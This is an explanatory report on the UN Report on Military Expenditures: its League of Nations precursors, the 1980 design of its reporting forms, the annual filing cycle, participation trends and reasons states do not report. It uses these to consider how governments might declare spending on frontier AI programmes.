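# The UN Report on Military Expenditures as a Model for Declaring Government Spending on AI

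## What the UN asks states to report, and how the system began

The United Nations Report on Military Expenditures, or UNMilEx, is a system through which governments tell the UN each year how much they spent on their armed forces. It has run since 1981 and was called the Standardized Instrument for Reporting Military Expenditures until 2011. Any of the 193 member states may submit figures by 30 April each year for the latest fiscal year for which it has data, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) collects and publishes them. Only governments can file. They choose between a detailed table, a shorter one and a single total, and a country with no military spending can file a "nil report".

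General Assembly resolutions recommend that states report their military spending, or call upon them to, but filing is voluntary. Most governments send nothing in a given year.

UNMilEx is what diplomats call a confidence-building measure, a step, often voluntary, by which states show each other what they are doing in order to reduce mistrust and miscalculation. Giving advance notice of military exercises is a familiar example, and reporting a budget is a less obvious one. A government that cannot see what a rival is buying has to guess, and if it is cautious it guesses high. The rival then sees the resulting build-up and guesses high in turn. Regular spending figures might interrupt this cycle. UNODA's *Military Expenditure*, the office's public guide to the system, says that annual reports would give insight into spending patterns, but that this is only a first step, after which officials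 from different countries might meet to discuss their budgets.

Spending figures can also reveal a military buildup early. The United Nations' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1980), which assessed the first trial of the system, sorted costs partly by when they would produce usable force. Running costs pay for what an army can do now, equipment and construction for what it will be able to do in some years' time, and research and development for the long term. A jump in research spending is therefore a warning well before any weapon appears, and the absence of a jump is reassuring. The report also recognized that much of a country's military potential comes from things it bought long ago, so one year's budget is a rough measure of what a state is adding to its arsenal but a poor measure of how large the arsenal already is.

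### The League of Nations yearbook

The idea of states reporting on their militaries is older than the UN. Article 8 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, committed members to exchange "full and frank information" on the scale of their armaments. The League's Council authorized a yearbook in July 1923, which ran from 1924 to 1940. The first edition was a series of monographs, one per state, with statistics on armed forces, defence budgets and economic potential for war. According to David Lincove's *Key Sources of Multinational Data on Conventional and Nuclear Armaments*, the thinking was that knowledge of other countries' arms would reduce suspicion of their intentions. Sixty states reported their defence budgets between 1925 and 1931, according to United Nations (2010), a joint study by UNODA and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which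 estimates military spending from open sources.

The figures in the League's yearbook were not comparable between countries, because the Secretariat took them from national budgets without recasting them on a common system. In March 1929 a British member of parliament asked for a memorandum on what the principal countries' armed forces had cost over a period of years. According to Hansard (1929), the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, replied that countries prepared their estimates on bases too different for a memorandum to be really informative. He referred the member to the League yearbook, which had the same problem.

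A committee of the League's disarmament conference then tried to solve it. The League of Nations' *Report of the Technical Committee* (1933) contains a "Model Statement" of defence spending, with separate tables for land, naval and air forces, a fourth for the total, and reconciliation tables that let a reader trace the figures back to the national accounts. The committee distinguished two uses of the statement. One was limitation, where a state has to prove that it stayed under an agreed ceiling, and someone must adjust the ceiling when currencies lose value. The other was publicity, for which even budget estimates might be useful, since they come out long before the final accounts. The report states in a heading that the tables do not allow a comparison of different countries' armaments.

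By then the yearbook was recording an arms race. *Armaments Race*, a newspaper dispatch from London later in the decade, used it to report that military spending had risen eighty per cent in five years, but cautioned that the figures covered only the budgets of national defence departments. Publishing spending figures did not visibly slow rearmament. That is some evidence against expecting much from publicity alone, though the 1930s were a hard test for any confidence-building measure.

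### The 1973 proposal

Article 26 of the UN Charter refers to maintaining peace with the "least diversion" of the world's resources to armaments. From the 1950s the Soviet Union turned this principle into a demand for direct cuts in military budgets. Michael Spies's history, *United Nations Efforts to Reduce Military Expenditures* (UNODA, 2019), describes a 1958 Soviet proposal for France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States each to cut their military budgets by 10 to 15 per cent and put part of the savings into a fund for developing countries. The General Assembly voted it down. In the disarmament talks of the early 1960s, the United States argued that states should first exchange information on their spending and work out how to measure and verify it. Both sides largely kept to these positions for the next 25 years.

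In September 1973 the Soviet Union tried again, proposing that all five permanent members of the Security Council, including China, cut their military budgets by 10 per cent in the next financial year and give a tenth of the savings to developing countries. This time the Assembly agreed, by 83 votes to 2 with 38 abstentions, and set up a special committee to distribute the funds. The committee never formally met because China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States declined to join it. The United States objected that there was no standard concept of military expenditure, that nobody could verify the cuts, and that a country's aid obligations had no sensible connection with the size of its military budget.

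Alfonso García Robles, the Mexican delegate, had anticipated this and introduced a companion resolution under the same agenda item, asking the Secretary-General for an expert study of how such reductions might work. The Assembly adopted it on the same day by a somewhat larger majority. The Soviet resolution led to no cuts, but UNMilEx developed fairly directly from the Mexican one.

### Designing and testing the table

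The experts reported in 1974 that states would have to agree on what a military budget contains before they could negotiate about its size. The Assembly then asked for a closer analysis of four matters: the definition of military spending, the valuation of resources under different economic systems, changes in prices, and the conversion of currencies. A new group delivered its answer in September 1976. It had a definition of military expenditure and a draft table for reporting it, with types of cost in the rows and parts of the armed forces in the columns. (The price and currency problems stayed open, and mostly still are.)

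The United Nations' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1977), written by budget specialists, gives the clearest explanation of why limits on military spending were proposed. Earlier arms control had dealt with forces and activities, but a state under a ceiling on missiles can still build better missiles. A limit on spending would cover everything that contributes to military capability, including research and development, and so could restrain improvements in quality as well as growth in numbers. The report also argued that states had to trust one another before real disarmament could happen, and that a flow of spending reports would help to create that trust. Building confidence was therefore already one of the aims in 1977, but as a stage on the way to cuts.

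In 1978 the Assembly ordered a practical test. A panel of specialists from seven countries, under the Peruvian economist José Encinas del Pando, prepared the form and its instructions, and in September 1979 the Secretary-General sent them to every member state. Fourteen states filled in the form: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, West Germany, Indonesia, Italy, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States. Together they reported about 176 billion dollars, which the panel estimated was 35 to 40 per cent of world military spending. The United States accounted for three-fifths of the reported total.

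The replies foreshadowed later problems. France found the table too detailed and answered in its own budget categories. The United States explained that its outlays (money actually spent) were readily available only under the headings Congress uses to grant funds. Norway completed the form but complained of the time this took, because its defence establishment uses different subdivisions. Sweden had no great difficulty. France, Italy and Mexico sent budget plans instead of the outlays the panel had asked for.

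The United Nations panel concluded from the trial that the table was a viable and practical means of reporting and needed no further testing. That conclusion seems generous, because no Warsaw Pact government took part (Romania, a member of the pact, had an officer on the panel but sent no figures). The table had therefore never been tested on a centrally planned economy, where the dispute over comparable budgets was sharpest. The trial showed only that a willing government with reasonably open accounts could fill in most of the main headings.

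The panel acknowledged that the goals for the table conflicted. The designers wanted it to reflect military capability, which required new categories and special detail, and to make verification easier, which required a lot of detail and links to other national statistics. They also wanted it in use quickly, which required familiar categories and little detail. The panel added that a table for voluntary, confidence-building reports has different requirements from one for policing a spending limit, and that its own table was necessarily a compromise. But it was clear that the system's "ultimate aim" was to provide a basis for negotiating reductions.

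The UN General Assembly adopted the system on 12 December 1980 by 113 votes to none, with 21 abstentions. Resolution 35/142 B, *Reduction of Military Budgets*, recommends that all member states report every year, beginning preferably by 30 April 1981. According to its preamble, reporting would increase confidence between states by making military matters more open, and was also "an important first step" towards agreed and balanced reductions.

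### From cuts to transparency

The reductions never happened, and the dispute that blocked them was partly about the UN reporting form. Western governments held that states needed comparable, reliable data before they could negotiate cuts, and that widespread use of the form was the way to get it. The Soviet Union and its allies regarded the technical work as a distraction and a delay. They submitted no reports during the 1980s, and in 1982 they switched from abstaining on resolutions supporting the system to voting against them.

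Each side had a point. The Soviet Union argued that if every state cut its own budget by a tenth, nobody would need a common measure. But without an agreed definition of military spending, a government that kept its weapons research in a civilian ministry could cut its declared defence budget by 10 per cent and give up very little, and no outsider could object. The Soviet Union also had some grounds to suspect delay, because the demand for data first suited governments in no hurry to cut. In 1979 the United States supported a resolution on freezing and reducing military budgets while stating that, "under the present circumstances, no limitation is practicable".

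A working group of the Disarmament Commission, a UN body open to all member states, spent most of the 1980s drafting principles for future cuts in military spending. By 1986 it had reached consensus on nearly everything except one paragraph, on transparency, comparability and reliable data, which was still unresolved in 1989. Romania then submitted the principles to the General Assembly without the reference to the reporting system, and the Assembly adopted them over Western objections. UNODA's history records no further step by either body towards agreed cuts.

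At that same session the United Kingdom introduced a resolution on "objective information on military matters", written with the Soviet Union, which had finally accepted the reporting system. Governments were coming to treat openness as a goal in its own right, separate from any near-term plan for cuts. India, Brazil and Iraq each objected that transparency was secondary to actual reductions, much as the Soviet Union had argued for fifteen years.

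The titles of the Assembly's resolutions changed with the purpose. The 1980 text was about the "reduction of military budgets". The title became "Military budgets" in 1989, "Transparency of military expenditures" in 1991, and, for one session in 1993, "Reduction of military budgets: transparency of military expenditures". It has stayed the same since the UN General Assembly's *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (1994).

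The wording changed more gradually. In 1994 the Assembly still hoped that better information would contribute to "concrete disarmament agreements" as well as to confidence. By 2009, the resolution that the United Nations study of 2010 compares with the original listed the benefits as trust, lower tension and conflict prevention, and no longer linked reporting to budget cuts. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the 1st Committee* (2025), from the committee that handles disarmament, shows that the transparency item is still on the Assembly's agenda under the heading "Reduction of military budgets". The report also lists a sub-item with the same name, under which nobody submitted a proposal.

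Under the 1994 resolution, states were to keep using the 1980 table "for the time being", and a shorter alternative arrived only in 2002. UNODA and SIPRI thought this mattered a good deal. The designers had wanted to show what the large military powers were spending, so that negotiators could find places to cut. A small state that wants to reassure its neighbours has little use for most of the table's rows, and the two organizations listed the irrelevance of many categories among the likely reasons governments do not report.

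### Limits or reassurance for AI

Anyone who proposed a similar declaration for artificial intelligence would also have to settle its purpose. The declaration would probably cover frontier AI programmes, meaning state-run or state-supported efforts to build or run AI models near the most capable of their time. The UN's budget experts wrote nothing about these programmes, so the parallel is an inference from the military record and may fail in places.

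If the aim is to set limits, the 1977 argument applies rather well to AI, since a spending ceiling would affect research before there is any finished system to count. The same difficulties also apply. Before the first figure meant anything, governments would need a common definition of AI spending, including a rule for public money that reaches private companies, and a way to detect spending moved to another ministry. A state that insisted on all this first would appear to be stalling, while refusing it would suggest that a state had something to hide.

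Reassurance requires less. One total, filed on the same basis every year with a note on what it leaves out, might be enough to show a rival that no crash programme is under way. Consistency with the country's own figure from the year before would matter more than matching anyone else's definition. This aim is closer to the present diplomatic mood on military AI. In the United Nations record of the 2025 disarmament debate, the Republic of Korea's delegate presented a resolution, prepared with the Netherlands, that planned informal exchanges on the subject.

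In 1980 the panel designed one form both for limiting military spending and for reassuring other states, and left the choice between these purposes for later. The resulting table had more detail than reassurance needed, and no negotiator ever used it to set a limit. This suggests deciding before designing a form for AI spending whether a government's figure is meant to be a ceiling that others can hold it to or a way to reassure them.

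## The forms and the yearly reporting cycle

The UNMilEx year begins in February, when UNODA sends the member states' missions to the UN a diplomatic note requesting their figures by 30 April. In 2025 it sent the note on 7 February. According to the Secretary-General's July 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, UN staff emailed reminders in March and April, and on 2 April UNODA and SIPRI held an online training session for more than 40 representatives of governments and regional organizations. Andorra answered within twelve days. Another 46 governments filed by the deadline and 15 more in May and June, and the July report includes the late figures.

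### What to count

*A Practical Guide to State Participation in the UN Report* (Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues, 2022), a SIPRI manual for the officials who fill in the forms, quotes the General Assembly's recommended definition of military expenditure. The definition covers everything a government spends on the "uses and functions" of its armed forces. The reported figure should be "an actual outlay in current prices and domestic currency", so a government reports in its own currency without correcting for inflation.

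The headings on the forms cover the army, navy and air force, any other force that could conduct military operations, central administration and command, UN peacekeeping, and military aid to other countries. Pensions count too. The definition leaves some questions open, such as when a border guard is a military force, and each government decides that for itself.

Governments also decide how much detail to give. In its note for the following year's cycle, UNODA (2026) advises each state to choose the form that suits its accounting system and the level of detail in its military budget.

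### The standardized form

The standardized form descends from the table that the Assembly adopted in 1980. Its rows are types of cost, under four headings:

| Type of cost | Subdivisions |
|---|---|
| 1. Personnel | Conscripts; active military personnel; reserves; civilian personnel; military pensions |
| 2. Operations and maintenance | Materials for current use; maintenance and repair; purchased services; other |
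| 3. Procurement and construction (investments) | *Procurement:* aircraft and engines; missiles, including conventional warheads; nuclear warheads and bombs; ships and boats; armoured vehicles; artillery; other ordnance and ground force weapons; ammunition; electronics and communications; non-armoured vehicles; other. *Construction:* airbases and airfields; naval bases and facilities; electronics facilities; personnel facilities; training facilities; other |
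| 4. Research and development | Basic and applied research; development, testing and evaluation |

There are ten columns and a total. Five are for military forces: strategic (usually taken to mean long-range nuclear forces), land, naval, air and other. The other five are for central support, administration and command; UN peacekeeping; military assistance and cooperation; emergency aid to civilians; and "undistributed" spending, which the government has not assigned to any other column.

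The form has 28 rows at its finest level, so a government that completed every cell would enter 280 figures, excluding subtotals. No state used the form in its full detail in 2020 or 2021. Wezeman and colleagues think the likely reasons are that the form is complex and differs from national accounting. They reviewed the budget documents of nearly 150 countries and found that the form's terms and structure did not match those documents.

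The forms from 2025 also have gaps. New Zealand and Cyprus filled in only the total column. France reported 17.0 billion euros of procurement as one sum and left all eleven types of equipment blank. It was the only nuclear-armed state to use this form, and no government entered anything in the row for nuclear warheads. Only Thailand used the column for strategic forces, where it entered the headquarters of its armed forces. Under a voluntary system, governments may leave a row for the most sensitive item empty, and the same should be expected of a row for, say, the cost of training a government's largest AI model.

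A blank is also ambiguous, because the forms print a dash both for zero and for "not available". Germany's dash beside conscripts means that it has none. Japan explains in a note that its dashes beside the types of construction mean that its budget divides construction differently, but most governments give no explanation.

### Germany's form for 2024

Germany's form for 2024, which the government filed on 25 April 2025, is among the fullest. Here it is in condensed form, in millions of euros, with the four smallest columns that Germany used added together:

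| | Land | Naval | Air | Central support and command | Other columns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 5,680.8 | 1,501.6 | 2,644.3 | 13,740.4 | 1,365.1 | 24,932.2 |
| Operations and maintenance | 1,526.4 | 2,305.1 | 6,434.3 | 9,065.5 | 1,530.6 | 20,861.9 |
| Procurement and construction | 5,678.9 | 3,716.0 | 6,474.9 | 4,960.6 | 563.7 | 21,394.1 |
| Research and development | – | – | 203.2 | 2,706.7 | 7.5 | 2,917.4 |
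| Total | 12,886.1 | 7,522.7 | 15,756.7 | 30,473.2 | 3,466.9 | 70,105.6 |

The full version shows both what Germany bought and which service it was for. For example, Germany spent 4,265.1 million euros on aircraft and engines, of which 3,747.0 million was for the air force and 385.4 million for land forces. The split between services is less informative than it looks, though, because 43 per cent of all spending is in the column for central support and command. That column includes 1,280.2 million euros of ammunition, which the individual services presumably use.

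The table's total also leaves out part of Germany's military spending. In its explanatory remarks, the government states that readers must add 267.3 million euros of "specific financing expenditures", which brings military spending to 70,372.9 million. It divides the extra sum between land, naval and air forces and central support, but not by type of cost. The correction is less than 0.4 per cent, too small to matter much for a judgement about German military power, but anyone who copied the total from the table would have the wrong figure.

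Research and development came to 2,917.4 million euros, about 4 per cent of the table total. Of this, 573.1 million went to basic and applied research and 2,344.3 million to development, testing and evaluation. In 1980 the UN's experts singled out research spending as the earliest sign of a build-up, and Germany's form lets readers compare that spending from one year to the next. But nobody could work out from the form how much Germany spent on military AI, because it has no row for software or computing. Money for military AI could be in research and development, in electronics and communications if the ministry bought chips, or in purchased services if it rented computing power from a company.

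### The shorter forms

The UN added the simplified form in 2002 to encourage more states to report, though the number of reports peaked that same year and has since fallen. It keeps the four main types of cost as rows and has four columns, for land forces, naval forces, air forces and "others", which leaves 16 cells to fill in. The rows are broad:

- Personnel covers pay, pensions and related taxes, for soldiers and for civilians who work for the military.
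- Operations and maintenance covers food, fuel, clothing, spare parts, travel and office costs.
- Procurement and construction is for substantial investments in weapons, equipment and facilities.
- Research and development covers everything from basic research to the testing of new military capability.

Wezeman and colleagues list a fifth heading, "other", but the forms in the July 2025 report have only these four.

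Governments may complete as much of the simplified form as they like. Sweden filled in all 16 cells for 2024, while Lithuania gave only the totals for three of the rows. Estonia put 55 per cent of its spending under "others" and explained that a central support command pays for most things, which makes a breakdown by service difficult.

A single-figure report is even shorter. Israel's report for 2024 gave only one figure, 172,769 million new shekels. In a nil report, a government declares in one sentence that it has no armed forces and had no military expenditures. Eight governments filed nil reports in 2025, including Kuwait, although it has armed forces. UNODA invites nil reports because they help give a global picture of military spending.

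The Assembly's resolution also lets states use formats developed for similar reports to other international or regional organizations, so that they need not do the work twice. In 2025 only Qatar used another format, and the UN counted its submission as a report although it was a short paragraph with no figures. Qatar stated that its military spending was restricted to the narrowest scope, strictly limited to conventional weapons, and meant for defending national security and sovereignty.

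The July 2025 document lists 62 reports: 23 standardized, 23 simplified, 7 single-figure, 8 nil and 1 in another format. Governments gave less detail than these numbers suggest. Kazakhstan's report, for example, is counted as standardized, but its printed entry is a single figure. Only 34 of the 62 reports contain an amount for research and development, and one of those, Ireland's, uses that row for its costs under the European Union's common security and defence policy. Only five governments gave separate amounts for research and for development: Germany, Latvia, the Netherlands, Romania and Switzerland.

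### From the national budget to the form

Most of the work is finding the right lines in the national budget. Some governments use a functional classification, which sorts spending by purpose, such as defence or health, regardless of which ministry spends the money. Others use an institutional classification, which sorts it by ministry. UNMilEx uses the functional classification, so an official whose government does the same can more or less copy the defence lines.

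If the country's budget is organised by institution, the official starts from the defence ministry's total and adds the military spending of other bodies. For example, another department may pay military pensions, the interior ministry may run paramilitary forces, and the foreign ministry may give military aid to other states. A few countries also buy weapons through special funds. The official should leave out military aid the country receives, if possible, because the donor is supposed to report it.

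Wezeman and colleagues work through an example for the simplified form, using a real 2021 budget, in billions of dinars, from a country they call "A". The defence ministry's budget has four lines, and pensions appear elsewhere as a separate item.

| Line in A's budget | Place in the simplified form |
|---|---|
| Wage | Personnel |
| Military pensions | Personnel |
| Non-wage recurrent | Operations and maintenance |
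| Domestic development | Procurement and construction, with research and development included |
| External financing | Not in the table, but mentioned in the explanatory remarks |

Country A's total is therefore the sum of the wage, pension, recurrent and development lines. In the remarks, A would state that personnel includes pensions, that procurement and construction includes research and development, and that it spends nothing on paramilitary forces. It would also state how much military aid it received from abroad.

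Two of these matches are educated guesses. "Recurrent" suggests a cost that comes back every year, so operations and maintenance is the closest heading. Wezeman and colleagues assume that "external financing" means foreign military aid. An official in A's finance ministry could quickly check both. The missing research figure is harder to supply because A's budget does not separate research from procurement. A government whose accounts did not separate AI from other computing would have the same problem with an AI declaration, even if it was willing to report.

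SIPRI's *Compendium of examples to A Practical Guide to State Participation* has sample forms for countries that had not reported for 2019 and 2020. In the sample form for Benin, which covers 2021, SIPRI entered 34,391.6 million West African CFA francs for personnel, 7,244.0 million for operations and maintenance, and 11,840.8 million for procurement, construction and research combined. Transfers and subsidies matched none of the headings, so SIPRI put the remaining 563.9 million in an extra row called "other", bringing the total to 54,040.3 million.

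A more detailed national budget does not always make reporting easier. Bolivia publishes a very detailed budget but does not explain what each line covers, so SIPRI could suggest only a single figure. Wezeman and colleagues also recommended the single-figure form for another state, whose defence ministry had a 59-page budget, because condensing it into 16 cells would take too long.

A government is better placed than an outsider to fill in the forms. SIPRI judged that Bangladesh's public budget for 2021 did not fit the simplified form and suggested reporting a single figure instead. For fiscal year 2024, Bangladesh nevertheless filed a simplified form with amounts for each of its three services. Its officials presumably knew what the budget lines meant, or had access to accounts that SIPRI did not.

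### Filing and explaining the figures

The deadline of 30 April falls before many governments have closed their accounts for the previous year, and some publish final figures more than a year after that year ends. Many therefore report what they planned to spend, although the definition calls for actual outlays. Wezeman and colleagues consider a planned figure submitted on time to be a significant contribution, and suggest that governments send the final figure later. The two can differ noticeably, as in 2024, when Czechia's defence ministry spent 159.0 billion korunas, about 5 per cent more than its approved budget of 151.2 billion.

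An authorized official then logs in to UNODA's online reporting tool with a username and password issued to the country. The UN General Assembly welcomed the tool in 2017, and 71 per cent of reporting states used it in the 2025 cycle. States that cannot use it may email their forms.

The official enters the fiscal year, the currency and the unit of measure. The unit should be no larger than one ten-thousandth of total spending, to keep rounding errors small. A country that spends 100 billion can therefore report in millions but not billions, although the example in SIPRI's guide reverses the two. The fiscal year can be whatever 12 months the country uses. New Zealand's figures for "2024" run from July 2023 to June 2024, while Japan's begin in April 2024, so they overlap by only three months.

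The last part, the explanatory remarks, is optional. The Assembly invites governments to use them for information such as military spending as a share of gross domestic product, major changes since the previous report, and defence policy. Only 16 of the 62 reports in 2025 came with remarks, and some of those reports would be badly misleading without them. Montenegro, for instance, entered the spending of its whole army in the column for naval forces. Japan explained that its figures include 32.4 billion yen that its Digital Agency budgeted for a defence ministry system. An AI declaration would need many notes like Japan's, because governments often buy computing through one body for use by another.

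In its 2026 note, UNODA also encourages states to report their spending on military space activities, which the forms leave out, and suggests using the remarks to do so. This is in line with the recommendations of a 2013 UN expert group. UNODA could invite figures on military AI in the same way without changing any form. Such an invitation might get little response, since no state mentioned space in the remarks in the July 2025 report. It would also miss civilian AI programmes, however large, because UNMilEx covers only military spending.

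### Publication and resolution 80/12

Until 2025, governments' figures appeared in both UNODA's online database and a yearly report by the Secretary-General. The July 2025 report was 94 pages long, and most of those pages were tables.

Germany and Romania tabled the current resolution on the system, 80/12, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. The resolution changes little for governments. It repeats the call for reports in the previous resolution, 77/33, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2022, and keeps the same deadline and choice of forms. The Assembly also encourages governments to tell the Secretary-General about problems with the system and their reasons for not reporting. They can do this through the online tool, and UNODA shows their views in the database.

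The online database has probably replaced the printed report as the place where governments' figures are published. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to send governments a note each year listing which reports had arrived and were available online. UNODA then announced in February 2026 that it would make the year's submissions public through the database, which updates automatically when a government files online. It linked this to UN80, a UN reform initiative that includes a review of how the organization produces documents such as the Secretary-General's reports. UNODA did not state outright that the printed report had ended, but it named no other place of publication for the figures in its note.

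Unlike a printed document, a database can take in late reports. The July 2025 report had 62 submissions, and by the following February UNODA counted 66 for the year. But a database can also lose earlier figures. To replace planned spending with final figures through the online tool, a government has to ask UNODA to delete its existing report. When the Secretary-General still published the figures in print, anyone could look up what the government had first declared. Now that depends on whether UNODA keeps the old versions. A register of AI spending could easily avoid this problem by keeping every version with its date, so that other states could see when a government revised its figures and by how much.

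## Which states report, which do not, and why

About a third of the UN's 193 members now report their military spending in a given year. UNODA counted 66 reports in 2025, about 50% more than in the early 2020s but still fewer than in the 2000s.

| Year | Reports |
|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 23 a year on average |
| 1991–2000 | 32 a year on average |
| 2001–2009 | 74 a year on average |
| 2002 | 81 (the peak) |
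| 2017 | 41 |
| Spending for 2019 | 47 |
| Spending for 2020 | 43 |
| 2022 | 45 |
| 2023 | 64 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | 66 |

The averages come from the United Nations study of 2010. The peak and the figures for 2019 and 2020 come from Wezeman and colleagues, and the other numbers come from the UN's yearly documents. The 2017 number comes from that August's UN General Assembly document and excludes any later reports. UNODA's public guide mentions a training workshop in April 2026 but gives no count for that year.

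Participation rose in two steps. When the Soviet bloc broke up, its former members began to report, and the yearly average rose from 23 to 32 states. The second step was larger and quicker, with 61 states reporting in 2001 and between 75 and about 80 a year after that until 2008. In 2009 the number dropped to 59. UNODA and SIPRI noted the decline in their 2010 study but did not explain it.

Few governments report every year. By 2010, 124 states had filed at least once, but only 30 had sent data every year from 2001 to 2009. The gaps make the reports less reassuring because they interrupt year-to-year comparisons.

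### Why counts for the same year differ

UN documents give three different totals of governments reporting for 2024. The General Assembly document of July 2024 lists 54, the July 2025 document gives 57, and UNODA's note of February 2026 gives 58. All three can be right, because governments continue to file after the Secretary-General's report is ready in July.

Late submissions can greatly change the apparent trend in participation. In the printed reports, the number of submissions nearly doubled, from 32 for 2022 to 59 for 2023. With late submissions included, it rose from 45 to 64, an increase of about two-fifths.

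Sources also assign reports to different years. UNODA counts Germany's form for 2024 under 2025, because Germany filed it that year. Wezeman and colleagues use the year of the spending. SIPRI's yearbook for 2015 uses the year of the Secretary-General's request, whose deadline fell in the following April. The yearbook also leaves reports from non-members of the UN out of its other totals, and counts a state that filed both the detailed and the short form only once. Even careful counts differ slightly. The regional tables in the 2010 study add up to 80 reports for 2002, one fewer than the usual figure.

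### The regions

The 2010 study lists reporting states by the UN's regional groups. The last column below groups the 62 governments in the UN General Assembly document of July 2025 the same way.

| Group | Members in 2010 | Had ever reported by 2010 | Reports in 2002 | Reports in 2009 | Reports by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 53 | 19 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Asian and Pacific | 53 | 29 | 15 | 9 | 10 |
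| Eastern European | 23 | 22 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 24 | 15 | 7 | 11 |
| Western European and other | 30 | 30 | 26 | 22 | 23 |

Three-quarters of the states in the two mostly European groups reported in 2025, compared with about one in six elsewhere. No African government appears in the July 2024 list, and the only one in the 2025 list, Liberia, filed a nil report. As a result, neither document contains any figures for military spending in Africa.

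European states lead in reporting partly out of habit. Western states filed about 60 per cent of all reports between 1981 and 2000, and ten of the fourteen countries that tried out the form in 1979 and 1980 were still reporting in 2025. The exceptions were Canada, Indonesia, Norway and the United States.

### The share of world spending

A count of reports gives San Marino and the United States equal weight. One can estimate the share of world military spending that the reports cover by matching the July 2025 list with the figures in *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2024*, SIPRI's yearly fact sheet (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2025).

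Of the ten largest spenders, only Germany, France and Japan are on the list. The United States, China, Russia, India, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine are missing, and they accounted for 65 per cent of world military spending in 2024. Nineteen of the top 40 spenders reported figures, and together they spent about 542 billion dollars, or 20 per cent of the world total of 2,718 billion. The 19 exclude Kuwait, which filed a nil report for a year in which SIPRI put its spending at 7.8 billion dollars. Countries outside the top 40 together spent 7 per cent of the world total, so the reports covered between 20 and 27 per cent.

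That is less than the estimated 35 to 40 per cent that 14 states covered in the 1980 trial, before the system officially existed.

The July 2024 list had eight fewer states but included the United States. By the same 2024 spending estimates, the governments on it accounted for at least 57 per cent of the world total. Between the two lists, the number of reports rose by 15 per cent, while the share of world spending they covered fell by nearly two-thirds. Ebo (2025), speaking for UNODA in *Follow-up on Resolutions and Decisions Adopted at the Previous Session*, called the higher number a welcome development and did not mention that the United States was missing from the later list.

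Much of the increase also added little spending data. Fourteen governments joined the list of reporting states in 2025 and six left it. Four of the fourteen filed nil reports, and a fifth, Qatar, sent a paragraph without figures. The six that left included Colombia, Denmark, Pakistan and the United States.

These shares leave out the four reports that reached UNODA after July 2025. If all four came from small countries, the shares would hardly change, but if one came from the United States, coverage would return to 57 per cent or more.

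The absence of the largest spenders is mostly recent. According to the regional tables in the 2010 study, the United Kingdom reported every year from 1981 to 1999 and again from 2001 to 2010. Russia reported every year from 2001 to 2010, the United States in nine of those ten years and Ukraine in eight. China had reported three times. Of the seven missing countries, only India and Saudi Arabia had never taken part. The four countries that used to report regularly accounted for nearly half of world military spending in 2024.

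The number of reports would probably be a poorer guide to the share of spending covered for AI than it is for military spending, because so few states have anything like a frontier AI programme. Dozens of governments could truthfully file nil reports, so participation could look high even if the register covered little of the spending. The register's administrator would do better to publish an estimate of the share of spending covered alongside the number of reports.

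### Secrecy

Secrecy cannot be why most non-reporting governments stay away, because they already publish their military budgets. Wezeman and colleagues found that 152 of the 168 states whose military spending SIPRI estimated for 2021 published their military budgets in official sources. Only 43 states had reported to the UN for 2020, so more than a hundred governments were publishing a budget at home but not reporting to the UN. SIPRI (2020) had reached the same conclusion from case studies, and found that many states also had figures available for arms purchases.

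A published budget may still say very little, though. UNODA and SIPRI looked into this in 2010. They took the 90 states that had given the UN data for at most one of the fiscal years from 2002 to 2008, and sorted them by the military spending information available online:

| Information online | States |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| A single total | 25 |
| A basic or very basic breakdown | 21 |
| A fairly or very detailed breakdown | 16 |
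| No regular armed forces | 6 |
| No central government (Somalia) | 1 |

Complete secrecy could explain at most the 21 states in the first row, and some of those may have published their budgets only on paper. UNODA and SIPRI gave more weight to the first two rows together. Because about half of the 90 states published a single total or nothing, the two organisations concluded that states that did not report to the UN usually published little in general.

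A general habit of publishing little was a fair explanation for not reporting in 2010, when a bare total would not have filled even the simplified form. It is less persuasive now that governments can file a single figure. By this count, 62 of the 90 states already had enough online for a single-figure report, and six more could have filed nil reports. A habit of publishing little does not explain why those 62 governments withhold from the UN a number that is already on their own websites.

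Failure to report is hardest to attribute to secrecy in the 16 states with detailed budgets online. UNODA and SIPRI suggested two reasons for not reporting: a lack of political commitment and a reluctance to disclose confidential military information. The second reason fits these states poorly because their governments had already published roughly as much as they would enter on the simplified form. South Africa, for example, did not respond to the UN between 2002 and 2007, although it published a very detailed defence budget and regularly answered SIPRI's questionnaire.

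Secrecy explains non-reporting better for Russia than for any other large power. SIPRI (2026) estimates that the classified part of Russia's "National Defence" budget grew from 73 per cent in 2024 to around 79 per cent in 2025. But Russia could still file a total, as Israel did for 2024, when it was at war and its military spending rose by 65 per cent. Secrecy does not explain non-reporting by the United States, whose published accounts are detailed enough for Liang and colleagues to put its 2024 spending on the F-35 combat aircraft at 61.1 billion dollars.

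### Capacity, priority and benefit

Lack of capacity is a better explanation for some poorer countries. Of the 77 states that sent the UN nothing for the fiscal years 2002 to 2008, 43 were African. Earlier SIPRI research on sub-Saharan Africa had found weak control over military budgets, little parliamentary involvement and widespread spending outside the published state budget. A finance ministry that does not know what its army spends cannot report it. UNODA and SIPRI thought that many African countries had both a lack of capacity and a culture of secrecy in the military, and said they could not separate the two.

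Moldova and Suriname filed in both 2024 and 2025, while the United Kingdom was on neither year's July list, so capacity to report does not explain the rest of the pattern. Capacity also matters less than it used to, because a single-figure report takes very little work. Armenia, for example, filed a table with five headings of its own in 2024 and a single figure in 2025.

The remaining explanation is that governments give reporting low priority, which UNODA and SIPRI considered more likely in 2010. Their best evidence is a comparison with SIPRI's own questionnaire, which asks governments for much the same figures. From 2002 to 2009, about 37 per cent of states answered SIPRI and 39 per cent answered the UN. Of the handful that had given the UN only one year of data, just two ever answered SIPRI. Governments seem to treat both requests as optional paperwork. If they objected to the UN system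 in particular, or to its form, they would probably respond differently to a research institute.

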